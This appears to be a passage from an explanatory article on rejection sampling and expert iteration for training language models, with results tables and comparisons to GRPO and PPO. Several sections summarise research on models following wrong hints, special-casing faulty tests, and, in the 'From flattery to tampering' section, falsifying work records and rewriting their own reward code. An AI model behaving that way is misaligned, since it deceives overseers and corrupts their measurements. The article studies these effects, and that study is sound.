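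The model answered 512 questions with a wrong hint, then answered them again with the hint changed to a different wrong option. The sycophancy score was the difference in how often the model chose the first wrong option, so 0 means the hint has no effect and 1 means the model always follows it. The model ended up following almost every wrong hint in one of the three runs with 50% accurate hints, two of the three at 75%, and two of the three at 90%. The score stayed near 0 at 10% and 25% and in the control. The Price estimate, averaged over the runs in each condition, finished within 0.016 of the measured change.

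The agreement is close, but it isn't a forecast, because calculating w requires the updated model. Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting. They came closer to prediction in another experiment, where they picked internal features (directions in the network's activity) by their correlation with correct answers before training a small model on grade-school math. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active during training, and those with a negative correlation became less active. These changes leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

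The hint experiment is easy to translate into rejection sampling. Suppose that a model copies the hint in 10% of its answers, and developers keep every correct answer. If hints are right with probability h and the model's other answers are right with probability a, the share of copied answers in the kept data is 0.1h / (0.1h + 0.9a):

| Hint accuracy | Copied share if other answers are 25% right | Copied share if other answers are 80% right |
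|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 6.5% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 28.6% | 11.1% |

Copying spreads only when the hints are right more often than the answers the model works out itself. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which fits the finding that hints no more accurate than that had no lasting effect. The same condition may also explain why runs with equally accurate hints ended so differently, since a model that learned the arithmetic early would have gained little from copying.

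The covariance identity also applies to rejection sampling, because it holds for every reweighting. It is more useful there in one respect, because developers choose the selection weights and can calculate the change in the data before updating the model. However, this calculation doesn't show how the model's behavior will change. In the reinforcement learning experiments, w includes the effect of the parameter update, whereas selection weights describe only the change in the training set.

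These experiments also have no between-prompt part. They measure behavior on a fixed set of prompts, and each prompt's answer probabilities sum to 1 before and after the update, so every prompt's average weight is 1. They therefore don't measure how much of a global rule's between-prompt effect would reach the model.

Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for an unwanted trait. The same penalty works on scores before selection.

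*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework called trait selection decomposition. The framework is meant to identify which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as reasoning about what will earn reward instead of about the task.

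An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly found that the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The same logic should apply to selected data. If a fixed number of examples covers more kinds of task, a trick that helps with only one kind appears in fewer examples, while a habit that helps with every kind can appear in all of them. Neither work tested this with rejection sampling.

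### Cheating learned from honest answers

Developers who want to keep a behavior out of a model can discard every answer that shows it. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, found a case in which the behavior increased anyway. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by cheating with special code for the faulty case.

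The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used another language model to filter out any remaining cheats. They also checked the data by hand and found two or three cheats that the filter had missed. This left 146 honest examples. They removed the instruction that encouraged cheating before training on these examples.

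On new problems of the same type, the trained model cheated significantly more than the original. A control trained on honest answers with the instruction left in place cheated less. The first model cheated almost as much as one trained entirely on cheating answers, but that comparison is uneven. The all-cheating model's training examples kept the instruction, so that model may have learned to cheat mainly when told to.

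The likely cause is the reasoning that precedes each program. Every program in the filtered data was honest, but 50% of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model reasons about passing the tests in 10% of its answers to the plain prompt and 40% of its answers to the encouraging one, and that this reasoning leads to cheating half the time. Of every 100 answers to the encouraging prompt, the filter removes the 20 that cheat. Of the 80 that remain, 20 (25%) still contain such reasoning. After training on these with the plain prompt, the model might reason this way 25% of the time instead of 10%. If half of that reasoning still led to cheating, the cheating rate would rise from 5% to 12.5%. Training on answers that end honestly works against this increase, but the experiment shows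 that cheating can rise anyway.

In the Price equation, an answer's weight is its probability in the filtered data divided by its probability under the training prompt. Filtering and changing the prompt both affect this ratio. If the instruction stays in the training prompt, only filtering affects it, and filtering removes test-focused reasoning more often than other reasoning.

The example also implies that a model that starts with more than 25% of such reasoning should cheat less after training. The results for other models agree with this. When Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same honest answers, without the instruction, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates. In every case the model still cheated more than one trained with the instruction left in.

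The evidence comes from only one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers did not train on the programs alone, which would have tested whether the reasoning is responsible. They also say this is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. But changing the prompt between sampling and training is common in rejection sampling. STaR does this with hints, for example, and reasoning shaped by a hint can pass the filter in the same way.

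### Traits in data that contain no sign of them

A person could have found the suspicious reasoning by reading Azarbal's data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a more puzzling effect, which they called subliminal learning. They used a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, to tell a model to love a certain animal, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and separators. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the remaining numbers without the system prompt, named that animal as its favorite more often. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

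The number lists contain no animals, so a filter that looks for animals can't stop the trait from spreading. Applying the Price equation to the training data doesn't reveal the trait either, because a trait that is absent from every answer has zero covariance with any weight. The model's behavior on other prompts still changes.

Later work found the effect to be fragile, at least in open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how complex a change they can make. As rank increased, the effect grew and then faded, and it disappeared when training updated all the weights. The effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. No rank produced the effect for dolphins, or in Llama 3.1, another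 open model.

The system prompt in the test also had to match the one in training. Here is how often Qwen named the wolf at rank 32, depending on which system prompt it had in each stage:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's default | Tested with none | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

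The model named the wolf about half the time when it had the default prompt in both training and testing. Removing the prompt for testing lowered this to 12.9%, about the same as for models trained with a different prompt. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the default prompt. When they switched off the added matrices at that word alone, little of the preference remained.

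These limits may not apply to the OpenAI models in the original study, because Cloud and colleagues trained them through a service that doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Open models also have a possible defense. According to Nief and colleagues, earlier research found that the trait is passed on through the tokens on which the two models' predictions differ, and that leaving those tokens out of the training loss eliminates the effect.

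In plain rejection sampling, the model that writes the answers has no preference that the model being trained doesn't already share, so one condition for subliminal learning is missing. That condition is met when developers sample with a special system prompt and then train without it, or when they fine-tune an earlier checkpoint on answers from a heavily trained model that came from it. Reading the selected answers won't reveal a trait passed on this way, so developers have to test the trained model itself, on prompts unrelated to the training data and with the same system prompt they used in training.

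## What happens when the cycle is repeated

In expert iteration, developers sample from the model they have just trained. A trait that became more common in one round therefore starts the next round at that higher rate. A small bias in the scorer can have a large effect after several rounds, even if each round uses few samples.

### How rounds compound

Suppose the scorer never changes and the model learns the best-of-n distribution exactly in each round. As in the BOND method, each round then raises F(y), the chance that an answer scores no higher than y, to the power n. After t rounds this chance is F(y)^(n^t), so t rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^t. For example, three rounds with 4 samples per prompt have the same effect as one round with 64, but use only 12 samples per prompt in total.

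Now take a habit that the scorer always prefers, such as opening with a compliment. If it appears in a share h of the original answers, its share after t rounds is 1 − (1 − h)^(n^t). With n = 4:

| Rounds | Equivalent single round | Habit that starts at 5% | Habit that starts at 0.1% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 19% | 0.4% | 0.64 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 56% | 1.6% | 1.84 |
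| 3 | Best of 64 | 96% | 6.2% | 3.17 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | nearly 100% | 23% | 4.55 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | nearly 100% | 64% | 5.93 |
| 6 | Best of 4,096 | nearly 100% | 98% | 7.32 |

A flaw in one answer per thousand hardly matters in a single round with a small n, but after six rounds it would appear in almost every answer. The KL divergence also grows faster than the sum of the rounds. Each round moves the model 0.64 nats from the previous version, but after three rounds it is 3.17 nats from the original, compared with the 1.91 that addition would give. Eight rounds would take it past 10 nats with 32 samples per prompt in total, while a single round would need roughly 60,000.

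If a model trained on the answers that passed a pass/fail filter learned their distribution exactly, every answer would pass in the next round, and further filtering would change nothing. Suppose a model solves a problem properly 20% of the time and passes with a trick 2% of the time. The trick would make up 9% of the passing answers after one round and stay at 9% in later rounds.

### Why real training moves less cleanly

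Fine-tuning on a few thousand selected samples doesn't reproduce the best-of-n distribution. If it did, ten rounds of RAFT with 32 samples per prompt would be equivalent to picking the best of about 10^15 samples from the starting model. But the trained model's average reward stayed below that of a single best-of-32 selection from that model.

Training can also amplify a habit more than the formula predicts, because a model may learn the style of the winning answers without learning what else made them win. The scorer described earlier mildly prefers lists, which make up 35% of the lowest-ranked answers and 65% of the highest-ranked. If the model learns the distribution of winning answers exactly and n = 4, the share of lists goes from 50% to 59%, 63% and 64.5% over three rounds, and can never exceed 65%. If the model learns only how often to write lists, while the scores within each style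 stay the same, the share goes to 59%, 68% and 75%, and keeps rising toward 100% with further rounds, even though the scorer's preference is mild.

The same kind of generalization makes repeated rounds useful on hard problems. With 16 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 2% has a 28% chance of entering the training data. Suppose training on other problems raises its pass rate to 5% in the second round and 10% in the third. The chance that at least one round produces a correct answer is then 94%, compared with 62% if all 48 samples came from the original model.

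### Restart or continue

After each round, developers can fine-tune either the latest model or an earlier checkpoint on the new answers. The original ReST method continues from the latest model, while STaR and *Beyond Human Data* restart from the base model. Restarting prevents the model from accumulating changes through many rounds of updates on the same problems, but a habit can still compound because the latest model generates the answers.

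*Beyond Human Data* compared the two options on programming. They gave similar results on APPS, the training dataset, but restarting gave much better results on HumanEval, a separate set of programming tasks. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found restarting crucial for the best results on grade-school math.

### Old samples or only new ones

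Meta trained five successive versions of the Llama 2 chat model with human feedback, the first four by rejection sampling alone. Up to the third version, each model learned only from answers sampled from the one before. The third version improved overall but got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming lines in poems.

Meta then began adding the top-performing samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but gives no figures. It had also judged the loss of rhyming qualitatively. Meta treated the loss as forgetting. If few prompts ask for poems, or if rhyme has little effect on the reward model's scores, new samples do little to preserve the skill as the model changes.

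Whether old samples also slow the spread of a habit depends on how developers combine them with new ones. For the habit that starts at 5%, with n = 4 and exact learning:

| Training data in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners from the newest samples only | 19% | 56% | 96% |
| Equal parts of the winners from every round so far | 19% | 37% | 53% |
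| The best answer to each prompt among all samples so far | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Adding winners from earlier rounds to the training data slows the spread of a habit the scorer favors, because the habit was rarer when those winners were sampled. Making old and new samples compete for selection speeds it up, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with the habit.

Older models can also solve problems that newer ones no longer can. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints during each training run and counted the benchmark questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the last one got wrong. These questions made up between 6.4% and 56.1% of a benchmark, depending on the model and the test. The runs that used supervised fine-tuning trained on correct answers sampled from a stronger model.

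The highest figures come from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test with four options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would score 65% on this measure, so the GPQA results are weak evidence of lost skill. On two math benchmarks, where lucky guesses are rarer, the figures were 6.4% to 29.8%. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues found that spreading 64 attempts over all eight checkpoints raised the chance of at least one correct answer on a math competition by 19 percentage points, compared with taking all 64 from the last checkpoint. Developers could also sample training data from several checkpoints, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

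### Retraining the scorer

Meta also kept retraining its reward models. It collected human comparisons weekly, using answers from the latest chat models, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on. By the end, Meta had more than a million comparisons.

New comparisons give developers a chance to correct a bias before it compounds. Suppose the scorer always prefers answers with the habit until developers retrain it, and then always ranks them last. With n = 4, an answer with the habit then wins only if all four samples have it. If developers retrain the scorer after one round, the next round cuts the habit from 19% to 0.1%. If they wait until after three rounds, the next round cuts it only from 96% to 86%, because for most prompts all four samples now have the habit. Two more rounds would bring it to 54% and then 9%.

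A retrained reward model that is neutral toward a habit would leave the habit at its current level. Retraining also can't remove a bias that the human raters share, because their new comparisons contain it too. If the reward model stays fixed, repeated rounds can cause the decline in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Gains and overfitting by round

The benefit of extra rounds usually runs out quickly. In *Beyond Human Data*, the larger of Google's PaLM 2 models reached 41% on the MATH test after two rounds and 41.9% after three. One round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%. Repeating the cycle helped slightly more than drawing extra samples from the original model, but most of the gain came in the first round.

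The second round on APPS made results worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily with each round, which suggests overfitting. APPS had 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH, so it is not surprising that results declined first on APPS. Tests on a broad set of other reasoning tasks showed no major loss.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, followed three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters through more rounds. They first fine-tuned each model on human-written solutions. In each later round, they drew 50 answers per problem, kept the correct ones and trained the latest model on them. Accuracy generally rose, then leveled off or slipped after four or five rounds. These are the best results on two math datasets:

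| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 53.9% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 68.9% | 11.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 69.1% | 15.3% | 18.7% |

Wu and colleagues tested whether the extra rounds had taught the models to solve harder problems. They took the test problems that Mistral 7B got right only after those rounds and gave them to the version from before, allowing it up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once, so the extra rounds had mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

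### What the model loses along the way

Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers per problem from Mistral 7B after each round and found that as its accuracy improved, its answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations. Variety fell among correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the removal of errors can't fully explain the loss.

Repeatedly fine-tuning Mistral 7B on correct answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems significantly lowered its accuracy on algebra problems from MATH and widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest of them.

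They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one. Repeated DPO improved accuracy on the algebra test, but the gain came from the easier problems and the gap still widened. Learning from wrong answers therefore didn't by itself prevent the narrowing.

Not every study finds that repeated rounds narrow a model's range. In *Beyond Human Data*, the fine-tuned model had a higher pass@k than the base model for every k tested. Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration raised pass@96 on GSM8K from 72% to 80% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The size of that gain depends on the baseline, because their starting model had already trained for four epochs on human solutions, and a version trained for only two had a pass@96 of 76%. Pass@k also measures variety only indirectly.

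The losses can extend to abilities the training never addressed. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model for many rounds on the best of n chat answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first, then declined too.

The remedies tested, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights, all preserved more of the old abilities but reduced the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights of the models from before and after this training gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. On two of three benchmarks, it also did better than mixing in pre-training data, in amounts up to four times the size of the chat data.

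### From flattery to tampering

Selection can only amplify behavior that appears in the samples, but training on one kind of bad behavior may make a worse kind appear. Denison and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using expert iteration on a series of tasks in which the scorer rewarded increasingly serious misconduct. The first tasks rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views. Later ones let the model falsify a record of its work, and the last gave it access to the code that computed its reward.

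Training on the early tasks made misconduct more likely in some later ones. After training on every task except the last, the model rewrote its reward code in a tiny fraction of attempts, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers then trained the model not to flatter, this tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

The tasks were artificial and made cheating easy, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary rejection sampling would lead to such behavior. It does suggest that new behaviors are a concern as well as the 5% habit. If the scorer rewards a new behavior, even a rate of one in a thousand is enough for later rounds to amplify it.

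### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling throws wrong answers away, while GRPO also learns from them. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If only one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If seven are right, each gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

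This also changes how much each prompt influences training. In large groups, the total upward push on a prompt's correct answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. For three prompts with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02, GRPO divides the push 33%, 51% and 16%, whereas keeping every correct answer divides the training data 74%, 25% and 2%. In small groups, the hardest prompt still often has no effect, because a group of eight answers to it contains no correct one 85% of the time.

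Early comparisons favored the simpler method. Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on two sets of math word problems, with either expert iteration or PPO, and rewarded only correct final answers. Each cell gives accuracy for the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models:

| Test and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after training on human solutions | 41% / 48% | 48% / 53% | 44% / 51% |
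| GSM8K, no human solutions | 5% / 3% | 31% / 40% | 32% / 41% |
| SVAMP, no human solutions | 6% / 5% | 58% / 69% | 44% / 51% |

Expert iteration stopped improving after two rounds when the model had first trained on human solutions, and after four or five otherwise. In the first case, it drew about ten times as many samples as PPO, but both took about a day. Havrilla and colleagues think the two methods' results were close because neither explored much beyond what the model could already do. They expect PPO to have an advantage when the scorer is an unreliable reward model, because PPO limits how far the model can move, which also limits reward hacking. In Dong and colleagues' chat experiments, however, RAFT beat PPO with a learned reward model, which doesn't quite match that expectation.

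*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with GRPO on about 860,000 math problems. Each round sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and RAFT trained the current model on the correct ones. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch of samples. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, and stops raising the token's probability once that ratio passes a limit.

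| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce, without all-right and all-wrong prompts | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Averaged over three math benchmarks, RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO. It learned faster at first, but after about 100 rounds its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++ had lost much more of its entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on successes concentrates the model's probability too soon, so it stops producing new approaches. When they loosened the upper limit on the probability ratio, RAFT++ kept more of its entropy and performed better late in training.

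The same study also tested Reinforce, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved it the most. Without this filter, training makes every sampled answer to such a prompt less likely without showing the model a right one. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all right helped little on its own.

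Rejection sampling automatically skips prompts for which every sampled answer is wrong, which is more valuable than skipping those for which every answer is correct. Unlike GRPO, it still trains on problems the model always solves, and this may contribute to the loss of entropy.

### Newer results favor learning from failures

Two studies from 2026 found much larger gaps. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 synthetic counting problems of mixed difficulty, using 19,200 samples each for GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Rejection sampling drew all its samples from the base model at the start and kept every correct one, while GRPO drew new samples at each of 300 steps. Rejection sampling raised accuracy from the base model's 67.3% to 69.6%, and GRPO raised it to 78.8%, even though Chaudhry tuned only the rejection-sampling runs.

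Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where its accuracy was 58% and the base model's was 29%. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers that rejection sampling kept were for hard problems. Limiting the number of answers kept per problem might therefore have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry did not test this.

Chaudhry also tested whether repeating the cycle would help, using the 73 problems that the base model solved sometimes but not always. One round of rejection sampling reached 66.9%, three rounds reached 70.1% and GRPO reached 77.8%. The two extra rounds closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO. That estimate is uncertain because testing the same model on another machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points, which is not much less than the 3.2-point gain. GRPO's remaining lead could come from learning from failures, sampling far more often or using a higher learning rate.

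As in the study by Wu and colleagues, GRPO mainly made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. It did not let the model solve more kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

Frequent sampling can't explain every gap between training methods. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to judge which of two to five programs was correct without running them. Their version of RAFT sampled new answers during training, as GRPO did, and made the same number of updates. GRPO was still about 12.6 points more accurate at each of three model sizes. For the larger models, RAFT's reward leveled off or fell during training, while GRPO's kept rising.

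Rejection sampling may work especially poorly on this task. Random guessing picks the correct program 32% of the time, so many of the kept answers probably have the right verdict but worthless reasoning. GRPO penalizes the same reasoning when it leads to a wrong verdict. However, at 14 billion parameters, a training step cost $12.91 with RAFT and $36.99 with GRPO, and the two methods were almost equally accurate at telling correct programs from nearly correct ones.

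These results are consistent with the close match that Xiong and colleagues found. RAFT did well with hundreds of thousands of problems, fresh samples in every round and answers that are hard to guess. Each of the newer studies lacked at least one of those conditions.

Earlier reinforcement learning research that Chaudhry cites tested rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. Rewards alone improved single-answer accuracy but lowered pass@k at larger k, while penalties alone often matched GRPO. If that holds generally, the main drawback of training only on successes is that the model's answers become less varied, which matters more with each additional round.

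Developers can also combine the methods, but the order and the data matter. *PhysProver* (2026) reports applying GRPO to a model that writes formal physics proofs, after rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same prompts. Gains in one area of physics offset losses in another, and overall accuracy stayed at 35.6%. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes the reverse order for a recommendation model. Its developers used GRPO to train specialists for separate domains, then fine-tuned a general model on successful reasoning sampled from those specialists. The results were mixed, and in some domains the model became no better, or slightly worse, at ranking the right item first.
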